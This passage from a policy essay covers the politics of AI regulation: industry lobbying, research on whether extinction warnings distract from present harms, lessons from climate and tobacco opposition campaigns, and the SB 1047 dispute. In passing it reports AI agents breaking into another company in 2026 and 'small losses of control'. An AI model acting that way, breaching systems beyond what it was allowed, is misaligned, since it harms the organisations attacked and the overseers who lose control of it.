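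The industry's defenders are also inconsistent about who may advise governments. In Chalfant (2026), *AI titans influencing regulation*, Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's affiliate Build American AI, calls it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at arm's length. This view is reasonable, and it applies to Anthropic too. Jeff Hauser, who campaigns against corporate influence in government, answers in the same article that AI companies should be regulated but should not write the regulations. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argues similarly from the left, supporting regulation but not on terms that Anthropic and OpenAI choose. Many people who want stricter rules than the companies do are worried about regulatory capture.

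### What would settle it

Both sides can accept most of the facts about who paid whom, but they disagree about whether concern about AI risk, and the resulting policies, would survive without the money and the commercial advantage. Critics think the concern would shrink to a small group of enthusiasts. Supporters think the incidents of 2026 would have alarmed people anyway, and they can point to Bessent and Wiles, who pressed for more scrutiny from inside the Trump administration without EA's help.

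Anthropic and OpenAI could provide the best evidence about their motives by supporting rules that cost them more than their rivals. The SAFE AI Act, which includes liability rules and government evaluators, is a good opportunity to do so. If the two companies back audits but lobby against liability, Sacks will look more right than he does now, but if they support both, it will be hard to keep calling their position a bid for protection.

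Some changes would reduce the problem whatever the motives are. Congress could pay for its own technical staff, which Horizon's director said in 2023 would make programmes like his unnecessary. A regulator could choose each company's evaluator and pay for it from a levy. Researchers could compare how many new companies reach the frontier, and how fast the leaders' share of sales rises, before and after a law takes effect. They could also compare Tarbell fellows' articles with those of other AI reporters in the same newsrooms. Advocacy groups on both sides could publish their large donors and loans, starting with the Center for AI Safety's loan to Humans First.

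## The objection that talk of extinction hides present harms

David Sacks thinks warnings about AI help Anthropic get the regulation it wants. Critics who put present harms first also think the warnings serve AI companies, but they believe that while politicians discuss extinction, the companies escape regulation of what they are already doing.

### The case against extinction talk

The argument spread in June 2023, just after leading scientists and executives had signed their one-sentence statement on extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects the best-known versions. Timnit Gebru saw the warnings as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. An editorial in *Nature* said doomsday stories feed a race between nations and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of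 rules. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, made the case against "end-of-humanity hype" in *Scientific American* in 2023 and at book length in *The AI Con* (2025). Bender also explained elites' worry about extinction by saying that they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first" (quoted in Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, *Views on AI aren't binary*, 2024).

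The European version of this objection is about timing. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes it in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch. In December 1953, American tobacco executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, do the reverse and talk about future threats so large that current harm looks small. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were worried about discrimination and deepfakes. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. A few months later,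 according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

This sequence doesn't show that the warnings caused the retreat. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives planned it together, and companies had many ordinary reasons to lobby against the Act.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, give the most elaborate version of the argument. The term "AI" covers chatbots, small programs that help to find cancer in scans, and machines that nobody has built. They argue that people who talk about all of these as one thing come to imagine it as an agent with its own will, and then blame the agent instead of the company. Protesters who spray "F\*ck AI" on walls make the same mistake, and end up advertising the product by implying that it is powerful enough to destroy civilisation. Meanwhile, people neglect questions about energy, water, surveillance,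 working conditions and data ownership.

Critics who make this objection cite the Hugging Face breach. They say that talk of "rogue" agents turned a security failure at OpenAI into a story about unpredictable machines. They have a point, because OpenAI made mistakes before the breach, but such talk hasn't stopped California from suing the company.

### Critics who want more law

Unlike most of the industry's objections, this one usually comes with a demand for more regulation. The AI Now Institute helped organise the 2025 People's AI Action Plan, whose signatories include the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the National Employment Law Project and Friends of the Earth. Luccioni and LaCroix want officials to enforce negligence, consumer protection and antitrust law against AI companies. a16z also favours relying on existing law, but Luccioni and LaCroix want new laws on particular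 uses too, stronger protection for workers, and disclosure of the energy and labour behind each model.

A legislator who drops a frontier bill as a "distraction" and then does nothing about hiring software or data centres has not done what these critics asked. The industry can still use the argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said existing problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta later opposed S.B. 1047.

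More evidence that AI is dangerous won't satisfy someone who thinks the danger is already here and that nobody is enforcing the law. To answer this objection, supporters of AI risk policy have to show that their work doesn't reduce protection from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues test the objection by breaking it into steps. Critics say that extinction talk raises investment, gives executives a platform, lets companies steer debate towards the future and leads legislators to follow. For each step, they ask whether it happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in the same season that he signed bills on deepfakes. They conclude that the objection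 is largely unsupported, but concede some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent loss of control. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the main test of whether extinction talk distracts the public. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

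One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, presenting AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

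The table gives the average change that the extinction headlines produced compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

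If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. They fell only in Study 2, and that fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests (P = 0.051). It did not recur in Study 3, which was larger. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that Study 3 rules out a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The only clearly significant changes were the two increases in the top row and the increase for immediate harm in Study 1. In Study 3, participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Other message tests, such as those by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), also suggest that harms close to home worry people more than extinction does.

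These are good experiments, but some supporters draw stronger conclusions from them than they justify. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

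The study recruited participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced them by gender and ideology but didn't draw them at random from the population. They read five headlines once, whereas the critics are complaining about years of coverage. The study took place in 2024, before any AI agent had broken into another company. Most importantly, a participant can give every danger a high score, but a committee with ten hours for AI can't spend ten hours on each danger. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention inside institutions.

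### What lawmakers spend time on

State reports, bills and laws give some idea of how lawmakers divide their attention. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 US state AI committees that had published one and recorded which risks each report mentioned. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorted the 210 state bills of 2025 that could affect private companies' work on AI. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July.

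| Source | Frontier models and extreme risks | Present harms and uses |
|---|---|---|
| Committee reports (Migineishvili and colleagues) | 13% mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm; none mentions AI pursuing its own goals | 61% mention discrimination and toxicity; 44% mention misinformation |
| State bills, 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum) | 2.9% on frontier models; 5.4% on AI safety | 14.6% on government use; 11.7% on high-risk decisions; 9.6% on employment |
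| State laws, first half of 2026 (Babwah Brennen) | Illinois's bill, passed but not yet law; a whistleblower rule in Connecticut | 14 laws on companion chatbots; at least six on AI in health insurance |

News coverage shows a similar pattern. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risk made up no more than 9% of coverage in any region of the world.

So concern about extinction has not taken over the agenda, at least in the American states. But counting documents doesn't show how much effort each one took. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* lists 144 new state laws and describes the only two on frontier safety as headline-grabbing. Those two could have taken far more of a governor's time and political capital than twenty minor ones.

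The documents suggest that enthusiasm for AI draws more attention away from present harms than talk of extinction does. Migineishvili and colleagues also scored how thoroughly each committee discussed AI's benefits and risks. For government services, benefits scored 30 out of 36 and risks 21. On agriculture, the committees discussed benefits but no risks. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% of speeches dealt with AI and work. When speakers on that subject proposed a response, 55% of the proposals were for adoption and investment, 22% for regulation and 2% for compensating workers. The promise of growth probably explains better than fear of extinction why parliaments pay so little attention to displaced workers, although Chueri and Törnberg didn't count speeches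 about extinction.

The critics' best evidence is *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI model to classify 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents covered security, robustness and failures of governance more than most social and economic harms, and rarely discussed environmental damage, as Luccioni and LaCroix would expect. But most work on security and robustness has nothing to do with extinction, and the documents also neglected the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another, which many safety researchers worry about. The count includes bills that never passed and leaves out general laws, which provide much of the regulation in finance and health care.

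Babwah Brennen reports a more worrying change in 2026, a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado drastically narrowed its law, while frontier rules slowly advanced in Democratic states. A critic could reasonably blame talk of extinction for this. However, Trump's order against state AI laws had singled out Colorado's law and spared those on child safety and data centres. Babwah Brennen thinks federal pressure may have steered legislators towards those subjects, which explains the collapse better than talk of extinction does.

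### Two camps that overlap

The objection depends on the assumption that people worry either about present harms or about extinction. Bristow and colleagues describe the stereotypes behind this assumption, in which "AI ethics" people care about bias, inequality and workers and see the problem as social, while "AI safety" people care about uncontrollable machines and see it as technical. But they also find real differences. AI ethics researchers generally think uncontrollable AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. They also tend to put the worst-off first, while safety researchers try to protect the greatest number, including people not yet born.

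People who focus on present harms and people who focus on extinction both distrust companies' promises, want stronger regulation and fear that early design mistakes will be hard to undo. Many people fit neither stereotype. The labels also mislead, because "short-term" problems such as bias will be around for decades and loss of control is not only a distant risk. Bristow and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it might cause serious harm within a decade, and small losses of control already happened in 2026.

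The two groups also need many of the same tools. An auditor who checks a hiring program for discrimination and one who checks a frontier model for hacking skills both need access to the system and the right to see internal records. Illinois will require outside audits of frontier models from 2028, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, a review by the start-up lobby group Engine. Incident reports and liability can help people harmed by a chatbot as well as people harmed by an escaped agent.

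Campaigns have begun to reflect this. The October 2025 letter against superintelligence drew signers from well outside AI safety. In March 2026, unions, faith groups, progressives and conservatives issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose preamble names privacy, civil liberties, childhood and national security together. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that one group of the declaration's 34 principles covers corporate accountability. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute helped coordinate the declaration, so a sceptic might suspect that AI safety groups were borrowing other people's credibility. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

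A letter on the website of the Economic Policy Institute, a labour think tank, is better evidence of cooperation, because in it safety groups backed an agenda set by others. The letter asks Congress to put workers at the centre of AI law. Its signers include the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, alongside two groups that campaign on AI risk, the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI.

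### When the objection holds

Sharing tools doesn't help people whose injuries the law leaves out. A program that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants falls far below S.B. 53's threshold for catastrophic harm, however many reports the law requires. That omission does harm if legislators treat the frontier law as having dealt with AI, but not if other laws cover the applicants.

If Congress passed rules on catastrophic risk and in exchange preempted state laws on discrimination, chatbots and deepfakes, people would lose existing protections as a direct result of a safety law. The bills of late 2026 avoid this trade, but supporters of AI risk policy who accepted it would prove the critics right.

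The objection also holds against a company that calls for rules on future systems while fighting rules on its current products. Bristow and colleagues argue that talk of extinction benefits companies in this way whether or not the danger is real. Some ethics researchers want safety researchers to admit this before the two sides cooperate, which seems reasonable. Comparing a company's lobbying on frontier bills with its lobbying on chatbots, copyright and liability in the same session can show whether the objection applies to it.

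Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has suggested another kind of damage, which a count of hours would miss. She told the Inquirer that money on both sides has polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. If officials start to see every AI rule as part of the "doomer" agenda, civil rights protections may suffer along with bills on frontier AI.

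### Counting legislative attention

A better test would start from amounts rather than shares. Suppose a committee spends 100 hours on AI in one year, 90 of them on present harms, and 200 hours the next year, 150 of them on present harms. The time spent on present harms grew by two thirds, though a critic could call it crowding out because the share fell from 90% to 75%. Extinction talk would have displaced present harms only if the hours spent on them fell, or grew more slowly than they would have without it.

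Researchers could count hearing hours, staff assignments and enforcement budgets before and after sudden alarms, such as the extinction statement of May 2023 and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. They would need to compare committees that took up frontier bills with similar ones that did not, because interest in every AI subject has been rising. In 2025 California and New York passed the two frontier safety laws and also the first two laws on companion chatbots, which hints that work on frontier bills need not crowd out other AI bills. But both states have large legislatures that can work on several subjects at once. Legislatures with short sessions and few staff would be a much harder test. If bills on hiring or surveillance failed there in the years when a frontier bill took up legislative time, critics would have evidence they now lack.

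## How organised opposition worked in the climate and tobacco disputes

Critics of the AI industry sometimes compare it with tobacco and oil companies, which spent decades resisting regulation. Sociologists have studied such resistance most closely in American climate politics, where groups organised against a concern the public had already accepted. In a 1992 national survey, a majority of Americans thought global warming was already happening. Yet in July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 to reject any climate treaty that bound the United States but not developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments negotiated that December to cut greenhouse gas emissions, therefore had almost no chance of ratification.

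### How a concern loses standing

Tobacco companies had already worked out much of the method. They had been calling for more research since 1953, and a Brown & Williamson executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway concluded in 2010 that opponents of climate policy were using similar strategies. *You are right. I am ALARMED* (Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) gives two examples from this research: attacking individual researchers and faulting their methods. Some people took part in both disputes. Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had run a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, later spoke for the Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, when he accused the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, of corrupting peer review.

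In *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, the sociologists McCright and Dunlap (2000) made the first careful count of the opposition's arguments. They coded the claims in 224 documents on global warming, dating from 1990 to 1997, that 14 conservative think tanks had put on their websites. The think tanks disputed the evidence in 71% of the documents, mostly by calling it uncertain. In 62% they argued that policies against warming would do more harm than good, nearly always to the economy, and they were sure of this harm even though they treated the danger of warming as very uncertain. In 13% they said that a warmer world would be pleasant, with lower heating bills and less snow to shovel.

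They also questioned motives. In 18% of the documents, writers called global warming a myth or scare tactic of environmentalists and bureaucrats. One think tank's vice-president said that some scientists would "do anything" to keep their federal research grants, much as Sacks later blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI. The think tanks don't seem to have looked hard for evidence. None of the 224 documents mentioned a social scientist's peer-reviewed argument, published in 1994, that the IPCC cared more about research funding than about research.

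The think tanks needed scientists to dispute the science. In *Defeating Kyoto*, McCright and Dunlap (2003) studied five well-known American sceptics and found that four held posts at conservative think tanks. The sceptics wrote 20 of the 224 think-tank documents, and another 62 cited at least one of the five. The think tanks reprinted the sceptics' newspaper articles but none of their peer-reviewed papers.

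The message went out through press releases, radio advertisements, policy forums and press briefings for members of Congress, and conservative newspaper columnists repeated it. Elsasser and Dunlap (2013) describe a campaign that worked hardest when major policy looked imminent, and the documents' dates fit this. The think tanks produced 166 of the 224 documents in 1997, and in the two years before Kyoto they relied much more on short press releases and opinion articles than on books and policy studies.

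Opponents could make use of congressional hearings after Republicans won Congress in 1994, because the majority party calls hearings and draws up the witness lists. In 1995 a House subcommittee investigated alleged misconduct in environmental science. Lynn Rivers, a Democrat, asked the Republican John Doolittle which peer-reviewed work supported his doubts about damage to the ozone layer. He named Fred Singer, one of the five sceptics. When she replied that Singer didn't publish in peer-reviewed journals, Doolittle said he would not get involved in "mumbo-jumbo" about peer review. The hearings led to no formal action against any scientist.

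### From the science to the policy

Researchers sort these arguments into two frames. Speakers using a science frame dispute the facts, for instance by saying that carbon dioxide is good for the planet because plants need it. Those using a policy frame dispute the response, for instance by saying that renewable energy costs too much. Better evidence of warming may answer a science argument but not a policy one.

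Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, labelled about 87,000 paragraphs by hand and used them to train a model. The model then sorted 4.6 million paragraphs by 20 think tanks and 33 blogs from 1998 to 2020 into five main categories: warming isn't happening, people aren't causing it, it isn't bad, solutions won't work, and climate scientists and campaigners are unreliable. At first, the think tanks made the last two kinds of claim about equally often. After 2008, when Democrats were gaining power and promising climate legislation, attacks on solutions became their most common type of claim and remained so. In the spring of 2009, as the House narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions, the claim that climate policy is harmful made up more than 40% of the think tanks' claims. The blogs continued to attack the science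 more than anything else.

Arguments in Congress changed in a similar way. Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech in the United States Congress*, classified floor speeches from 1994 to 2024 and found that about a third of all contrarian claims concerned the cost of solutions. Speeches under President Biden were roughly five times as likely to challenge solutions as those of the mid-2000s. Members of Congress kept denying the science and mostly added the newer arguments to the old ones.

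*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) catalogued 12 arguments, in four groups, that people use to put off action without denying the problem. Someone making these arguments may even agree that climate change is serious (Lamb, 2020, *How ‘discourses of delay’ are used to slow climate action*). The table gives one climate argument from each group, beside an argument about AI that would fit the same group.

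| Group | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Other countries emit more | China won't slow down, so the United States shouldn't |
| Push solutions that change little | New technology will fix it | Companies' voluntary promises are enough |
| Emphasise the downsides | Climate policy hurts the vulnerable | Safety rules will ruin start-ups |
| Surrender | It is too late | Nobody can stop AI progress |

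The typology sorts arguments by their effect on policy, and an argument for delay can be correct. The United States could lose its lead over China if the wait between models were long enough, and putting that argument in the top row of the table doesn't refute it. Coan and his co-authors concede that their 2021 list includes some claims that mainstream experts share, such as doubts about capturing carbon from power plants. Supporters of action can also cause delay. Stern (2020), in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, criticises those who insist on transformational change and rule out smaller steps. The equivalent in AI would be opposing a disclosure law because it falls short of a halt to development.

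### The money

The best-known figure for the counter-movement's resources comes from the sociologist Robert Brulle. In 2014 he reported that 91 organisations, including think tanks, trade associations and advocacy groups, had a combined income of more than $7 billion from 2003 to 2010, as Jacques and Dunlap (2025) recount in *Foundations of climate change denial*. That is nearly $900 million a year, but the money funded all of these organisations' work, and conservative think tanks also work on subjects such as tax and health care. Calling it spending on climate denial is the same mistake as quoting $5.9 billion as the cost of EA's campaign on AI.

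Coan and colleagues combined Brulle's data with their own to test whether donors affected what think tanks said. Among 14 think tanks, those that got a larger share of their money from ten central donors spent more of their effort attacking climate science and scientists, and less attacking solutions. Some of the money came through Donors Trust, a fund that keeps its donors' names private. But the sample is small, and donors may have chosen think tanks that already said what they liked. The same doubt applies to claims that EA money created the alarm about AI.

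In Congress, whether a member made contrarian claims about climate depended far more on party than on fossil fuel jobs or donations. Coan and colleagues estimated that a typical Democrat's speech on climate had a 0.77% chance of containing such a claim, against 9.5% for a Republican's. The chance rose only to 1.24% for a Democrat whose district had unusually many fossil fuel jobs. Campaign contributions from fossil fuel companies also had a weak effect.

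### Whether it changed policy

Most of this research describes opponents' activity rather than their influence. A count of claims shows what they said and when, but a burst of claims before a vote doesn't show that any senator changed sides. The sociologist Justin Farrell came a little closer to measuring influence. According to Jacques and Dunlap, he analysed 40,785 texts by 164 organisations and found that their content reached newspapers and presidential addresses more than Congress. But this doesn't show that the texts affected any law.

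McCright and Dunlap make the boldest claim, that the conservative movement played a "decisive role" in defeating Kyoto. They examined 287 testimonies at 37 congressional hearings and searched seven large newspapers. In 1990, 33 newspaper articles cited at least one of five leading climate scientists, and 10 cited at least one of five sceptics. By 1996 and 1997, about the same number of articles cited each group. From 1995, the sceptics also gave about as many scientific testimonies in Congress as the other natural scientists did, not counting officials and environmental groups.

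The sceptics' parity with other scientists at hearings rests on small numbers. The five sceptics testified only 13 times in eight years, and they drew level in 1997 because one sceptic and one other scientist appeared. Mainstream scientists had largely disappeared from the witness lists by then, and industry representatives testified much more often than the sceptics. McCright and Dunlap also acknowledge other causes, including lobbying by fossil fuel companies, the slow onset of warming, journalists' habit of giving both sides equal space, and a fairly half-hearted effort by environmental groups. The campaign did not turn the public against the treaty either, since most Americans in 1998 still wanted the Senate to ratify it.

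The Senate vote doesn't fit McCright and Dunlap's theory well, because conservative think tanks can hardly have been solely responsible for a 95–0 result that included Democrats. The senators' stated objections were about cost and fairness to the United States, not the science, so if the campaign helped, its arguments against the policy probably mattered more than its arguments against the science. There is better evidence of influence after 2001, when President George W. Bush's White House published a review of climate policy whose section on Kyoto, according to McCright and Dunlap, read like an outline of the think tanks' claims.

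Slow influence of this kind is hard to measure. *Environmental Countermovements* (Brulle and Aronczyk, 2019) describes the opposition as a system that works at several institutional levels and on several time scales, so its effect may not show up in any single vote. Only 53% of Americans believe that most scientists think warming is happening, when the real agreement is over 99%. Jacques and Dunlap blame the opposition for this gap. Their explanation is plausible, but the poll can't separate the opposition's effect from those of party loyalty or poor science reporting.

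### Baum's warning about AI

Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked early on whether the same thing could happen with AI. In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018), he judged that most doubt about superintelligence was honest debate, but that companies would have a strong profit motive to play down the danger and avoid regulation. He expected such a campaign to do well because the subject is inherently uncertain and there are plenty of sceptics to quote. He wrote a second paper that year on how to respond, which he summarised in his institute's *October Newsletter*. He emphasised stopping misinformation from spreading, because psychologists have found it hard to correct once people believe it.

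His forecast of the tactics and money has been fairly accurate. Opponents of S.B. 1047 called the danger science fiction and warned about the cost to start-ups, and investors have since paid for election campaigns against candidates who want stricter rules. He was less accurate about which companies would do it. The heads of the leading AI labs signed the 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, while no group of tobacco executives ever gave the public a comparable warning about cigarettes.

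Executives issue the warnings, so questions about their motives are more reasonable than in the climate dispute. A climate scientist with a federal grant had far less to gain from a carbon treaty than Anthropic might gain from a licensing system. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* contends that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work" by drawing governments' attention to hypothetical future systems. Fear of superintelligence can therefore be a political tool, as skepticism about it can, though Baum's title mentions only skepticism.

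The state of the evidence is an even bigger difference. McCright and Dunlap judged the think tanks' claims against the climate consensus. They defended this by distinguishing "core" findings, which a field has settled, from "frontier" ones, and they accepted that outsiders had better grounds for questioning global warming when it was still at the frontier. Catastrophic risk from AI is at the frontier now. No scientific body has established its likelihood, and the best-known sceptics, such as Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton, are respected scholars. Opponents of AI risk policy therefore don't need to give sceptics posts at think tanks, and it would be wrong to call these scholars deniers.

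The AI contest is also less lopsided than the climate one. At the climate hearings, industry and its allies gave 60 testimonies and environmental groups gave 24. In AI, both sides have super PACs, and both get money from the industry. A climate campaigner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. AI's benefits could be large, so the argument that delay is harmful deserves a more careful answer than it did in the climate dispute. But the essay also notes that AI has only a handful of frontier developers, while climate change has billions of emitters, which might make AI easier to regulate.

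### Telling a tactic from honest dissent

Timing and coordination are poor signs of bad faith, because honest critics also know one another and speak up when a bill is about to pass. Better tests are whether the claim is accurate, whether the speaker has disclosed any interest in the outcome, and whether they correct errors.

A test of accuracy has to cover the conclusion drawn from a fact as well as the fact itself. It may be cold today, but it doesn't follow that the planet isn't warming. Likewise, the count of more than 1,000 state AI bills is accurate but is weak evidence of the burden on frontier developers. Some supporters also failed this test when they overstated Hoes and Gilardi's results. These judgements take some care. When Coan and colleagues had trained students label speeches, pairs of students agreed only about 80% of the time, and an expert had to settle the disputed cases.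 Their model's totals include fair objections to policy, so they call the totals at best an upper limit on misinformation.

Disclosure affects how much weight a claim should get. The Cato Institute's magazine published a well-known article by Richard Lindzen, one of the five sceptics, that began as a speech funded by OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Lindzen was a respected atmospheric scientist at MIT and the payment didn't make him wrong, but readers needed to know about it. The same goes for the Center for AI Safety's loan to Humans First and for Schachtel's work with a group that sides with Sacks.

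Whether a speaker corrects errors is probably the most revealing of the three, though it takes years to find out. Before Kyoto, nearly all of the fossil fuel industry denied global warming. Then BP and DuPont left the Global Climate Coalition, the main business group against climate action, in 1997, Shell in 1998, Ford in 1999 and General Motors in 2000. More and more companies acknowledged that warming was real, though some may have done so for public relations. The conservative think tanks, which had less money at stake, barely changed their position. By this standard Narayanan and Kapoor do well so far, and few supporters of AI risk policy have been as clear about what would change their minds.

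## The campaign against California's SB 1047

Claims about S.B. 1047, California's failed 2024 bill on frontier AI models, are easier to check than claims in most political fights. Every version of the bill is public, as are many of the letters opposing it, so readers can compare each claim with the bill's text at the time. Some opponents raised serious objections, others made false claims, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) did both.

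### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a loosely supervised AI system doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

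The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It applied to fine-tuned versions of these models only if the fine-tuning, or further training on new data, used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Wiener wrote in July 2024 that no publicly released model had yet reached the main threshold.

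The bill required a developer, before training such a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan with secrets redacted. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not release it if that risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and companies renting out large computing clusters had to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model. The bill also protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

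California's attorney general would have enforced the bill in civil court. If a violation caused injury or damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model just over the bill's cost threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) says the attorney general could have sued only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The bill sets a similar condition for these penalties but not for court orders or damages, so a judge might have allowed the attorney general to sue in more cases.

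### From introduction to veto

Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill the following February. Its sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security California Action. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May. Critics were already attacking the bill on social media, and the attacks grew much fiercer after the vote.

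In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) rewrote much of the bill. The most useful change removed an exemption for developers who could show, before training a model, that it would not be dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce had pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and the committee also found the exemption confusing.

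Legislators made a second round of changes in August, loosening the standard of care, removing criminal penalties, and replacing a planned regulator with a smaller Board of Frontier Models. They also narrowed the attorney general's powers at Anthropic's request. The company still didn't clearly endorse the amended bill, according to Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Both chambers passed the final version at the end of August by roughly three to one, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, a day before his deadline.

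### Objections with substance

Andrew Ng mainly objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its applications. Supporters replied that rules on uses would not prevent the harms the bill covered. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, gave the example of Al-Qaeda, which could adapt an open model for terrorism and would not comply with California law. This reply works for weapons, but it is weaker for the ordinary products that people also build on large models.

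A harder problem was who should be responsible for a model after someone else altered it. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible until another party had fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing needed to train a covered model. The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could manage this responsibility. It cited a leaked and possibly unreliable estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small units of text that models process. OpenAI's own guidance suggested that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, 65 million times fewer, could begin to change a model's behaviour. A stranger could therefore change a model substantially with a tiny fraction of the computing needed to shift responsibility. The committee let a regulator adjust the threshold from 2027 but did not solve the problem.

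Supporters replied that developers were already liable for carelessness under ordinary tort law, the law on compensation for harm. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, agree that the final bill mostly spelled out an existing duty. a16z's lawyers answered that contracts between software companies and their users often bar claims for purely financial losses. Their legal point is fair, but it hardly applies to a stranger injured by a weapon.

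The bill put the most pressure on open models. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming*, the law professor Mark Lemley said that companies releasing open code could not track what others changed in it, and that compliance would be a significant burden even after the bill was amended. Brookings reports that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that a developer who openly released a model with dangerous abilities had failed to take reasonable care. Supporters would say that the law should discourage such releases. Opponents could cite a July 2024 federal report that advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet.

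Critics also thought the science was too immature. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected in a letter to Wiener that the bill relied on tests and standards that did not exist (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also thought it neglected present harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. These objections don't depend on misreading the bill. In *Lies and deception*, even Garrison Lovely, a journalist who has harshly attacked the campaign, credits the writers Timothy Lee and Dean Ball with good-faith criticism.

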